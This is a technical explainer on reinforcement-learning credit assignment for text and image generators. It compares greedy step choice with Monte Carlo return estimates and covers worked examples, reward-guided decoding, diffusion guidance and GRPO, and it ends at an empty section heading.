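# Greedy Step Choices and Monte Carlo Return Estimates in Multi-Step Generation

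## Generation as a series of decisions, and the return of each

Generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, build each output in many small steps. A language model adds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An image model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Developers often want outputs that do more than resemble the training data, such as a correct proof or a picture that people enjoy looking at. So they give each output a score, called a reward, and try to make high-scoring outputs more likely, either by training the model further or by steering its choices while it runs.

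The reward is usually given for the whole output, but the model generates that output in steps. The greedy, or myopic, rule picks the step with the best immediate score. Another rule samples continuations of the output after a step, adds up the later rewards in each, and credits the step with the average total. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one that averages over random samples. Both rules come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions whose consequences arrive late, and both require describing generation as a series of decisions.

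### Three generators as decision processes

The standard description of a series of decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the next state, and rewards. A policy picks an action based on the state, and "Markov" means that the state holds everything about the past that matters for what comes next. For a generator, the state is the prompt and the unfinished output, the action is one generation step, and the policy is usually the model's probabilities. Steps run from 1 to $T$ in the order the generator makes them, $s_t$ is the state just before step $t$, and $a_t$ is the step itself.

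Language models fit this scheme most directly. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far. At each step, the next token is drawn from the model's probabilities, and appending it to the text gives the next state. The process stops when the model emits a special end token or the text reaches a length cap. Every step earns zero except the last, which earns the reward for the completed response. The state has to be the whole text because a single token carries too little of the history, as *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates with the token "brown" in a sentence about a brown fox.

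The amount of text that counts as one step is a choice. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) gives every token in a line of reasoning the same credit, which saves computation but loses detail. At the extreme, treating the entire response as a single action rules out feedback on individual tokens.

The founding description for images comes from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real pictures. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over a fixed number of steps. At each step, the state consists of the current noisy image, the prompt and the position in the schedule. The network takes the state and outputs the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that distribution,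 and this draw is the step. After the last step, the finished picture receives a reward. Black and colleagues, like most authors on diffusion, number the images downwards, from $T$ for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. If the steps are counted upwards, as for text, step 1 acts on pure noise and step $T$ produces the picture.

Treating generation as a series of steps makes it possible to compute the probabilities that training methods need to reinforce good steps. Nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a given finished image, but the probability of each Gaussian step has a simple formula. Flow-matching models, which are closely related, need one adjustment because their default sampler is deterministic. The same starting noise always leads to the same image, so the policy has no alternatives to compare. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching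 Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fix, which adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the update so that the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same.

The third kind of generator, the masked diffusion language model, writes text by filling in a fixed-length row of blanks. At each step it proposes a token for every remaining blank, keeps some of the proposals and turns the rest back into blanks. Kept tokens don't change in later steps, and no blanks are left after $T$ steps. The state is the prompt plus the partly filled row, and each step has two parts, choosing tokens and choosing which positions to keep.

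Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, argue that earlier training methods were wrong to count only the tokens as the action and leave out the choice of positions. They construct a small example in which a change to the policy raises the expected reward, yet a gradient that covers only the token choices is zero in that direction. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 128-token answers, their method solved 37.4% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, compared with 33.1% for an earlier method that left out the choice of positions. Their method also samples positions at random, whereas common practice keeps the most confident ones, so the gap does not measure only the effect of including the choice of positions.

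One way generation differs from traditional reinforcement learning problems, such as robot control, is that the chosen step directly determines the next state. A robot that decides to step forward may slip, but when a language model picks a token, exactly that token is added to the end of its text. In diffusion, the only randomness is in drawing the next image, which then becomes the next state.

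The reward is usually terminal, given only at the end, so the earlier steps have no scores of their own.

Generation also lets one save an unfinished output and continue it any number of times from exactly the same point. Kazemnejad and colleagues build their method on this property by feeding a partial text back into the model and sampling new continuations. They note that the property is rare elsewhere, and that Gym, a widely used toolkit for reinforcement learning, allows resets only to the starting state. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same property to locate credit. If continuations from one saved state end with different rewards, the decisions made at that state must account for the difference. Feeding the text back in does not undo outside effects, such as an email the model sent partway through its output.

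### Return, value and advantage

Write $r_t$ for the immediate reward, the score for step $t$ alone. The return of step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, with later ones shrunk by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

When $\gamma = 1$, a reward at the end counts as much as an immediate one. When $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters (Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

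If the only reward is a terminal reward $R$, the formula reduces to $G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a correct answer worth 1 is then worth less than 0.007 to a token 500 steps before the end. Papers on language models therefore mostly set $\gamma = 1$, as Han and Hu, Kazemnejad and colleagues and *Hista and Numca* (2026) do. Every step then has the return $R$. This is convenient, but the return of one finished output gives no way to distinguish a brilliant step from a useless one.

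To separate them one has to ask what would have happened on average, and three further quantities do this. The value of a state is the expected return when a given policy continues from it. The action value is the expected return when one takes a particular step first and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

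A positive advantage means a step does better than the policy's average choice in that state. All of these quantities depend on the policy that completes the generation. For example, the same half-written proof has a higher value when a strong model finishes it than when a weak one does.

When the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1$, the value of a state is the probability that the model, continuing from that state, gets the answer right. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a worked solution in which a single line of reasoning was decisive, and after that line the model always reached the correct answer. In a larger sample of competition mathematics problems, they found that most lines had little or no advantage over the state before them.

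Because the chosen step fixes the next state, the action value needs no separate estimate. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that the step leads to, so that

$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where the value after the final step is zero.

Suppose a model writes a three-sentence answer and a grader scores each sentence as it appears. The model uses each of two openings half the time. Opening A earns 0.5, and the next two sentences always earn 0.1 and 0. Opening B earns 0.2, the second sentence then earns 0.3, and the third earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6.

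| Opening | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (average) | Action value at γ = 0 | at γ = 0.9 | at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.956 | 1.1 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening B has the action value $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.81 \times 0.6 = 0.956$. The value of the empty page is the average over the two openings, 0.773, so B's advantage is $+0.183$ and A's is $-0.183$. The value of the state after opening B is $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.84$, and using it gives the same advantage for B, $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.84 - 0.773 = 0.183$.

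A single run through opening B, called a rollout, returns either 1.28 or 0.47, never 0.956. Since 0.47 is lower than opening A's return, one unlucky rollout would rank the openings in the wrong order.

The greedy policy is the case $\gamma = 0$. The action value of a step is then just its immediate reward, and the policy picks A. In this example the preference switches to B once $\gamma$ passes about 0.56. (The term is easy to confuse with greedy decoding, in which a language model always takes its most probable token. That rule maximises probability and involves no reward at all.)

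When the reward comes only at the end of generation, a greedy policy cannot rank the options at any step before the last, because they all earn zero. Acting greedily during generation therefore requires a way to score unfinished outputs.

### Scores for unfinished outputs

The score for a partial output usually comes from a reward model, a network that assigns a number to an output and is often trained on human judgements. For text, the reward model scores the prompt and the text so far with each candidate next token or sentence appended in turn. Reward models trained on judgements of single reasoning steps suit this use, but those trained only on complete answers can give misleading scores for fragments.

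A half-finished image is harder to score, because reward models for images learn from clean pictures and a noisy one looks like nothing they have met. The remedy is to predict the clean picture first. The noisy image is a known mixture,

$$\text{noisy} = \alpha \cdot \text{clean} + \sigma \cdot \text{noise} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{predicted clean} = \frac{\text{noisy} - \sigma \cdot \text{predicted noise}}{\alpha}$$

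where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are the shares of picture and noise at that point in the schedule. The network already estimates the noise in order to take its next step, so the prediction costs almost nothing extra. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, says what the prediction is when the network is accurate: the average of all clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one. The reward model then scores this predicted picture. In the flow-matching models that Savani and colleagues use, $\alpha = 1 - \sigma$. Their own version of the line omits the division by $\alpha$, which looks like a slip in notation, since the sampling procedure that they describe alongside it gives the correct result.

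The ideal intermediate score would be the expected final reward from the current state, which is the value at $\gamma = 1$. In *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) write out the approximation, which replaces the average reward over possible final pictures with the reward of the one predicted picture. The two can differ because the reward of an average picture need not equal the average reward.

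Using more computation for the prediction can help. Savani and colleagues take five small noise-free steps towards the clean image instead of a single jump. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) uses a deterministic sampler to finish the image from each saved state, then scores the finished image.

Both works then define the stepwise gain as the score after a step minus the score before it. Using this gain as the immediate reward connects intermediate scores to the return. Candidate steps from the same state share the same score beforehand, so the greedy policy, which chooses the largest gain, picks the step with the highest score afterwards. At $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate scores cancel, and the gains from step $t$ to the end add up to the final reward minus the current score. Since all candidates share that current score, their ranking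 depends only on the final reward.

Savani and colleagues plot the scores of two images generated from the same prompt. One score dips early and recovers, the other drops sharply a little later, and both finish at about 0.90. The steps that caused those drops count as mistakes at $\gamma = 0$, but at $\gamma = 1$ they also get credit for the recovery that followed.

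## How choosing the best-scoring next step leads to a poor result

A greedy policy does badly when the step that scores best now makes later rewards smaller or less likely. Suppose a generator takes two steps and must choose A or B as the first. A earns 0.5 immediately, and the second step then earns 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. B earns only 0.2 immediately, but the second step then earns 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise.

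| Choice | Immediate reward | Chance of a later reward of 1 | Action value at γ = 0 | Action value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The greedy policy compares 0.5 with 0.2 and takes A. It collects 0.7 on average, when B would have brought 1.0. In general, A is the right choice only if its lead in immediate reward covers what it gives up later:

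$$r_A - r_B \;\ge\; \gamma\,(V_B - V_A)$$

Here $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the values of the states that the two steps lead to. A's immediate score is 0.3 higher, but $V_B$ is 0.6 higher than $V_A$, so A is the right choice only when $\gamma$ is 0.5 or less. If A's chance of the later reward were 0.6, A would return 1.1 and the greedy policy would choose correctly, although it would still be ignoring later rewards. Greedy choice does no harm when the steps with the best immediate scores also lead to the best endings. In real generators this condition fails for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others.

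### Scores that do not forecast the finished text

In the example, the immediate reward counts toward the generator's objective. A guided language model is usually judged only on its finished text, so the score of the unfinished text is useful only as a forecast of the final score.

The usual method is reward-guided decoding, which leaves the base model unchanged. At each position the decoder takes the base model's most probable next tokens, often ten of them, appends each one to the text so far and computes

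$$\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + \beta\, r(\text{text so far} + \text{token})$$

where $\pi$ is the base model's probability, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The decoder then takes the token with the highest total, or samples one with a preference for high totals.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on complete texts may give a partial text any score. The model learns from pairs of complete answers, one of which people preferred. Training raises $\sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Partial texts never enter this formula, so training doesn't constrain their scores. In the extreme case, the reward model gives every partial text zero and every complete text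 the correct score. It fits the training data perfectly, but a decoder that uses it chooses the same tokens as the base model until the last one.

Actual reward models are not that bad, because some of what they learn from complete texts also applies to fragments. Rashid and colleagues used a separate reward model to score summaries of Reddit posts, and the average reward was −0.11 for ordinary sampling and 1.57 for decoding guided by a reward model trained on complete texts. On English-to-German translation, the same kind of guidance lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. Each of these BLEU scores has an uncertainty of about 3.5, so the translation result is only a hint that guidance can hurt.

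Rashid and colleagues fix this by training on beginnings as well. If people preferred one answer to another, the first five words of the preferred answer count as better than the first five words of the rejected one, and so on for every length. With enough data, the difference between the scores of two beginnings gives the probability that a text continuing the first would beat a text continuing the second. This raised the summarisation reward to 2.36 and the BLEU score to 33.2. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had already trained a reward model to score every beginning correctly, using a squared-error loss instead of comparisons. Rashid and colleagues at one point group that method with those trained only on complete texts, although its loss covers beginnings too.

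Even with the repair, scoring fragments can work much worse than scoring finished texts. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, the repaired method reached a reward of 0.21, compared with −0.18 for ordinary sampling and 1.15 for writing ten complete answers and keeping the best. On the Reddit summaries, scoring fragments and scoring finished texts did about equally well, at 2.36 and 2.2, so how much is lost by judging early depends on the task.

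*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, shows a flaw in the repair. It constructs a case with four answers to one prompt. The best answer and two poor ones share an opening, and a middling answer opens differently. In the data, the best answer beat the middling one, and the middling one beat each of the poor ones, so the shared opening won one comparison out of three. A reward model trained on beginnings therefore learns a winning probability of 1/3 for the shared opening and scores it below the middling answer's opening. The decoder then steers away from the only opening that can lead to the best answer. The score reflects how often the data continue an opening badly, which is a poor guide to how well it can end.

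A decoder could instead score an opening by its value under the base model, which is the average reward of the texts that the base model writes from it. Rashid and colleagues give a counterexample to this method too. One opening leads to a text with reward 6 or a text with reward −6, each with probability one half, and the other always leads to a text with reward 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the decoder takes the second opening and can no longer produce the text with reward 6.

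I​s that a mistake? It depends on what happens after the choice. If the base model finishes the text unaided, 4 is better than an even gamble between 6 and −6, and the average ranks the openings correctly. If the decoder goes on steering and can tell the two endings apart when it reaches them, the first opening is worth 6. Rashid and colleagues take the second view and argue that the score should not depend on the base model at all, since that is the model one is trying to improve. Their rule gives each beginning the score of its best continuation:

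$$V(\text{text so far}) = \max_{\text{next token}} V(\text{text so far} + \text{next token})$$

Applied repeatedly, the rule passes the reward of the best finished text back to the opening, which then scores 6. In tests on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, decoding with this rule reached a reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the model trained on beginnings, 1.15 for the averaging method and 0.98 for the unguided model. The comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the new reward model also has a different design that scores every possible next token in one pass. The rule also overrates some openings. An opening with one excellent ending that the base model would almost never write scores as high as an opening from which that ending is easy to reach.

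### Early choices that close off later ones

A text model that writes from left to right can't take a token back, but it writes the beginning before the end. Masked diffusion language models can fill in positions in any order, and most of them commit to the tokens with the highest probability. Some commit to a fixed number of tokens at each step, and others commit to every token above a threshold. As in the A/B example, the rule takes the best-looking option at each step and later steps can't undo it, though the score here is the model's own confidence rather than a reward. For instance, a model solving a word problem could fix the final number before it has written any of the working that should lead to it.

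Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, call this strategy greedy and myopic because it uses only the confidence at the current step, not that of the whole run. They generate four versions of the text in parallel. Each version still keeps its most confident tokens, but it also has a weight equal to the product of the confidences of all the tokens it has kept so far. When the weights become very uneven, the procedure duplicates versions with high weights and drops those with low ones. It outputs the version with the highest final weight.

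On four mathematics and programming benchmarks, with answers of up to 512 tokens, this raised LLaDA-1.5's average score from 49.4 to 53.0 and Dream-7B's from 51.8 to 56.4. The gains varied by benchmark. Dream-7B rose from 45.1 to 53.7 on the programming test HumanEval but stayed at 78.0 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. Four versions also take more computation than one, so the improvement comes from the extra attempts as well as from reducing the harm of greedy choice.

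Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* and found that the harm depends on how freely the model can choose which positions to fill. When LLaDA-8B-Instruct filled its answers in consecutive blocks of 32 positions, committing first to the tokens it was most confident in worked well. When it worked on all 256 positions at once, the same rule could do worse than filling positions in random order, and extra steps no longer helped. Blocks probably help because they force a rough left-to-right order, so an early choice can only affect nearby text.

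They then treated the order of filling as a decision process, with a reward only at the end, for a correct answer in few steps. They trained a small policy network, less than 0.01% of the size of the language model, by passing the final reward back to every decision in the run. It matched the confidence rules in the block setting and beat them when the model worked on the whole answer at once. Besides the token confidences, the network received little more than which positions were still blank and how many steps had passed. So the confidences contained useful information about the order, but filling the highest-confidence positions first was a mistake.

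### Rewards beyond the window

Looking two steps ahead would solve the A/B example because it would include the later reward. Looking further ahead helps only if the lookahead includes the reward that makes one option better than the other.

Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a small decision process. They work on simulated control tasks, in which an agent learns from short stretches of imagined behaviour generated by a diffusion model. Each denoising step refines the whole stretch at once, so the window is the number of moves in the stretch, not the number of denoising steps. In their example, the window is three moves long and the agent can start along either of two paths. The first path earns more within those three moves, so guidance towards high total reward favours it and misses a reward of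 10 that lies just beyond the window on the second path.

Counting four moves without discounting, Foffano and colleagues give the first move of the tempting path an advantage of −7. If the 10 is left out, that path is ahead by only 3. They measure advantage against the better path, whereas this report has so far measured it against the agent's average choice. The agent in the example picks each path half the time, so by the report's definition the tempting path's first move has an advantage of −3.5 and the other path's has +3.5. Foffano and colleagues guide the diffusion model with estimated advantages, which include value from beyond the window. On some of the simulated control tasks, this doubled the return of earlier methods. However, the method needs a learned estimate of value, and it can account for rewards past the window only as far as that estimate is accurate.

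The window matters most when the only reward comes at the end, because a greedy policy then has nothing to compare before the last step. A model trained with a one-step window on 200-token answers keeps behaving like the base model for the first 199 tokens, and the last token gets all the credit or blame. Rashid and colleagues derived the same behaviour from a reward model that gives zero to every partial text. A 20-step window provides a signal for tokens 181 to 200 but none for the first 180.

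With a terminal reward, there is little point in tuning the window, because any window that doesn't reach the end from every step leaves some steps without a learning signal. A one-step window needs intermediate scores, such as stepwise gains, and the result then depends on their quality.

### How large the loss can get

In the A/B example, the greedy policy loses 30% of the available return, but with other rewards it can lose almost all of it. Suppose A earns 0.01 immediately and nothing later, while B earns nothing immediately and 1 later for certain. The greedy policy chooses A and collects 1% of the available return. Lowering A's reward further, while keeping it above zero, makes this fraction arbitrarily small.

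An agent that looks ahead can still do poorly if it looks at the wrong moments. Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, proves bounds on the loss for agents that see what will actually happen over the next $\ell$ steps under every possible course of action. Merlis distinguishes this from planning, where an agent simulates possible futures without learning which one will occur. The bounds therefore don't apply directly to a generator that samples continuations.

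The construction is a tree with $m$ options at each of $\ell$ levels, and so has $m^\ell$ leaves. Each leaf independently has reward 1 with probability $m^{-\ell}$ and 0 otherwise, so on average one leaf has reward 1. The probability that at least one does is 0.63 or more. An agent that can see all the leaves from the top of the tree goes to one with reward 1 if there is one.

The trap is a single extra move before the top of the tree. Consider an agent that looks ahead at fixed intervals and uses up each view before it takes another. Its first look comes before the extra move, when the leaves are one step too far away to see. By the time it sees them, it is already part of the way down, and with $d$ moves left it can reach only $m^d$ of the leaves. Its chance of success is then about $m^{d-\ell}$. Merlis shows that with any fixed interval of up to $\ell$ steps the expected reward is at most

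$$m^{\,1-\ell/2}$$

while the best use of an $\ell$-step view earns more than 1/2. With two options per move and a view of 10 steps, the fixed schedule gets at most 1/16. With a view of 20 steps it gets at most 1/512.

Many controllers avoid this trap by planning as far as they can see, making one move, then looking and planning again. They also need an estimate of what lies beyond their view, and Merlis builds a second environment in which the usual estimates fail. The agent must choose between a line of states and a tree of the same depth before any reward comes into view. The usual method computes values backwards from the end and gives the same lottery the same value wherever it sits. But a lottery at the leaves of a tree is worth far more than one at the end of a line, because the agent can see all the tickets and pick a winning one. The resulting loss can be a factor of more than $m^{\ell/2-1}$.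 The same type of controller would be optimal in these environments if it had the right values, so the loss comes from the estimates and not from replanning after each move.

The exponential collapse probably does not carry over to text and images in most cases. In the constructed trees, nothing on the way down indicates which branch is good, whereas a pretrained generator already puts most of its probability on sensible continuations, and scores for partial outputs contain some information, as the Reddit results show. The trees most closely resemble a real task when very few continuations succeed and nothing along the way distinguishes them, as may happen in a long proof. A generator could not copy the well-informed agent in such a task either. With ten candidate tokens at each of ten positions, it would have to check ten billion continuations without being told which ones succeed.

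The point about timing does transfer. Merlis's remedy lets the agent choose how far to look ahead in each state, with a short view where little is at stake and the full view at the top of the tree. The mathematical solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues studied look similar. Only a few lines mattered much, so a fixed schedule would use most of its lookahead on the others.

### When greedy guidance works

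Greedy guidance nevertheless does well on many image tasks, and Blasingame and Liu (2025) offer a mathematical reason in *Greed is Good*. They compare two ways of steering a diffusion or flow-matching model without retraining it. The first, which takes more computation, runs the sampler to the end, scores the finished output and carries the gradient back through every step to correct the starting noise. The second, which they call greedy, predicts the finished output from the current state, scores the prediction, adjusts the current state to improve that score and moves on without revisiting earlier steps.

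Their greedy rule is much less short-sighted than the one that picks A over B. Its score already forecasts the finished output, so it corresponds to a rough estimate of the terminal reward rather than to $\gamma = 0$. The prediction jumps to the end in one step, which is the simplest numerical approximation (an Euler step) of the path the sampler would follow. They show that the greedy rule's gradient therefore differs from the ideal gradient by order $h^2$, where $h$ measures how much of the path remains. They also show that the point where the greedy rule settles lies within order $h^2$ of the target.

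When $h$ is small, halving the remaining path cuts an error of order $h^2$ to about a quarter. The result is reassuring for the last steps of generation but gives no useful limit for the first ones, where $h$ is large. The analysis is also idealised, because it covers models that mix clean data with Gaussian noise in fixed proportions and assumes that training has reached zero loss. The sampler is deterministic too, so the current state fixes the finished output. With no later randomness to average over, a gamble like the one after steps A and B cannot arise, and the only question is how accurately one jump predicts that output.

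The experiments support this reading. Blasingame and Liu restored photographs of faces with a random 70% of the pixels missing, and measured quality in decibels of PSNR, where higher is better. The one-jump method scored 30.87, compared with 31.12 for DAPS, a leading specialised method, and 25.46 for DPS, an older method that also steers by a predicted picture. Taking two smaller steps to the predicted picture instead of one made no noticeable difference. More steps did help on a harder task, reconstructing images with a wide range of brightness. The score rose from 25.07 with one step to 28.27 with five, compared with 27.12 for DAPS, although the results varied by about 4 decibels.

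One-jump guidance did worse than no guidance when the task was to generate small molecules with a given polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. The average error was 11.28 with one-jump guidance and 9.53 without guidance. Using five steps instead of one reduced the error to 4.18, and carrying the gradient back through all 50 steps of the sampler reduced it to 1.40. Even a crude forecast is probably close to the truth when restoring a damaged photograph, because the photograph determines most of the picture from the start, whereas a single target number leaves the shape of the molecule open.

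The argument for greedy choices is strongest when computation is limited. Blasingame and Liu also ran the more compute-intensive method with fewer steps per gradient. On polarizability, its error was 6.12 with four steps and 4.55 with eight, both higher than the greedy rule's error with five. It did better than the greedy rule only at sixteen steps, with an error of 3.45.

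## Estimating a step's long-term value from sampled completions

Both a reward model's score for a fragment and a one-jump prediction of the finished picture are guesses about how the output will end. The generator can instead finish the output any number of times, and the reward model can score the results. This way, it scores only complete outputs, which its training covered, and rewards that arrive late count without special treatment.

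The cheapest version needs a single output:

1. Sample an output from the current policy, from step 1 to step $T$, and record each state, step and reward.
2. Set $G_T = r_T$ and work backwards with $G_t = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}$.
3. Use $G_t$ as the estimate of the action value of step $t$.

If the three-sentence answer starts with opening B and its last sentence succeeds, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, working backwards gives returns of 1 for the last sentence, $0.3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$ for the second and $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.28$ for the first. One backward pass gives an estimate for every step without further sampling.

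This estimate is right on average, because the action value is defined as the average return. A single run can still be far off, as in the 40% of runs where opening B returns only 0.47. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent passes through the same state many times and averages the returns. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so after the first few tokens it hardly ever reaches the same state twice. Getting an average therefore requires deliberately returning to the same text and sampling several completions from it.

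The costlier form does this:

1. Sample an output and pick the states to evaluate, for example the start of each line.
2. Return to each of these states and sample $K$ completions from the current policy.
3. Compute the return of each completion and average them to estimate the state's value.
4. Credit each step with its own reward plus the change in estimated value that it caused.

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G^{(k)}(s), \qquad \hat A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma\, \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

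For right-or-wrong rewards at $\gamma = 1$, the estimated value is the fraction of completions that are correct. If eight of nine completions succeed from the start of a line and three of nine succeed from its end, the line has an estimated advantage of about −0.56. In the opening example, five completions after opening B would rank it below A only if all five failed, which happens about 1% of the time.

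Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that feeding text back into a language model does not exactly return it to an earlier state, because the decoder's stored intermediate results and the state of its random sampler are not restored. The difference can add noise to the credit of single tokens, so Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much they differ.

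### How the estimates enter training

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected total reward $J(\theta)$. The obstacle is that the reward does not depend on $\theta$ directly. The parameters only change how likely each output is. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ for any probability $p$, the gradient can still take the form of an average over sampled outputs $\tau$. With $\gamma = 1$,

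$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the output. The sum appears because the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Each term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that makes step $t$ more likely. So the formula amounts to sampling outputs and pushing up the probability of every step in proportion to the reward that the output earned.

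Two simplifications follow from one fact. The probabilities of all the options in a state add up to 1, so making one option more likely makes the others less likely, and the pushes cancel on average:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Multiplying every push in a state by the same number leaves the average at zero. Rewards earned before step $t$ are such a number. They are already settled when the model chooses step $t$, and no choice at that point can change them. They therefore add noise to the gradient and nothing to its average, and dropping them leaves the return from step $t$ onwards:

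$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t \Big]$$

A generator with only a terminal reward gains nothing from this, since it has no earlier rewards to drop.

The second simplification is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return, giving $G_t - b(s_t)$. The baseline can be any quantity that depends on the state but not on the step chosen there. Such a quantity is also a constant multiplier, so subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient. The two openings show why a baseline is useful. Suppose a single parameter sets the probability of opening B, currently one half, so that the push is +0.5 when the model samples B and −0.5 when it samples A. At $\gamma = 1$ the openings are worth 1.1 and 0.6.

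| Sampled opening | Push × return | Push × (return − 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30 | −0.5 × −0.25 = +0.125 |
| B | +0.5 × 1.1 = +0.55 | +0.5 × 0.25 = +0.125 |
| Average | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Without a baseline, sampling A makes A more likely, merely because its return is positive, and only the average over many samples points the right way. With the baseline set to 0.85, the value of the empty page, either sample points towards B by the right amount. (Opening B's 1.1 is itself an average, so real samples would still vary.)

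The state's value $V(s_t)$ is the natural baseline because $G_t - V(s_t)$ averages to the step's advantage. The sampled completions provide an estimate of that advantage to use instead of the raw return.

### One credit for the whole output

Most current training of reasoning models does something cheaper. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. In the usual form it also divides by the spread of the group's rewards:

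$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of output } i$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every token in an output gets the same value. If one output in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each token of the correct output gets +2.65 and each token of the other seven gets −0.38. GRPO then multiplies these values by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It clips the ratio to limit how far one batch can move the model, and it adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The clipping comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

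The baseline is the group's average, which includes the output being judged, so it depends on the steps in that output. Oba, Furuta and Okazaki (2026), in *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, show that for a group of $Z$ samples this shrinks the average gradient by the factor $(Z-1)/Z$ but keeps its direction. For a group of eight the factor is 7/8, which a slightly larger learning rate offsets. The baseline argument does not cover dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

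Giving every token the same credit does not distort the average gradient, apart from the effects of that rescaling and the clipping. With a terminal reward, the return of every step is $R$, and the group's average is a valid but crude baseline. A token that makes no difference appears in both right and wrong outputs, so its positive and negative updates cancel out over enough samples, but the number of samples needed is a problem.

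Credit can be badly misplaced within a single output. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed solutions to mathematics problems. More than 60% of these errors came after the fiftieth step, so in those solutions at least fifty sound steps take the same penalty as the wrong one. On a set of Olympiad-level problems, over 80% of the groups contained no correct output at the start of training. Every output in such a group scores zero, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

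This problem gets worse as answers get longer. Zhang estimates that a typical answer takes around 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. He considers uniform credit a crude approximation that works for the shorter answers.

### SeqGAN and the partial sentence

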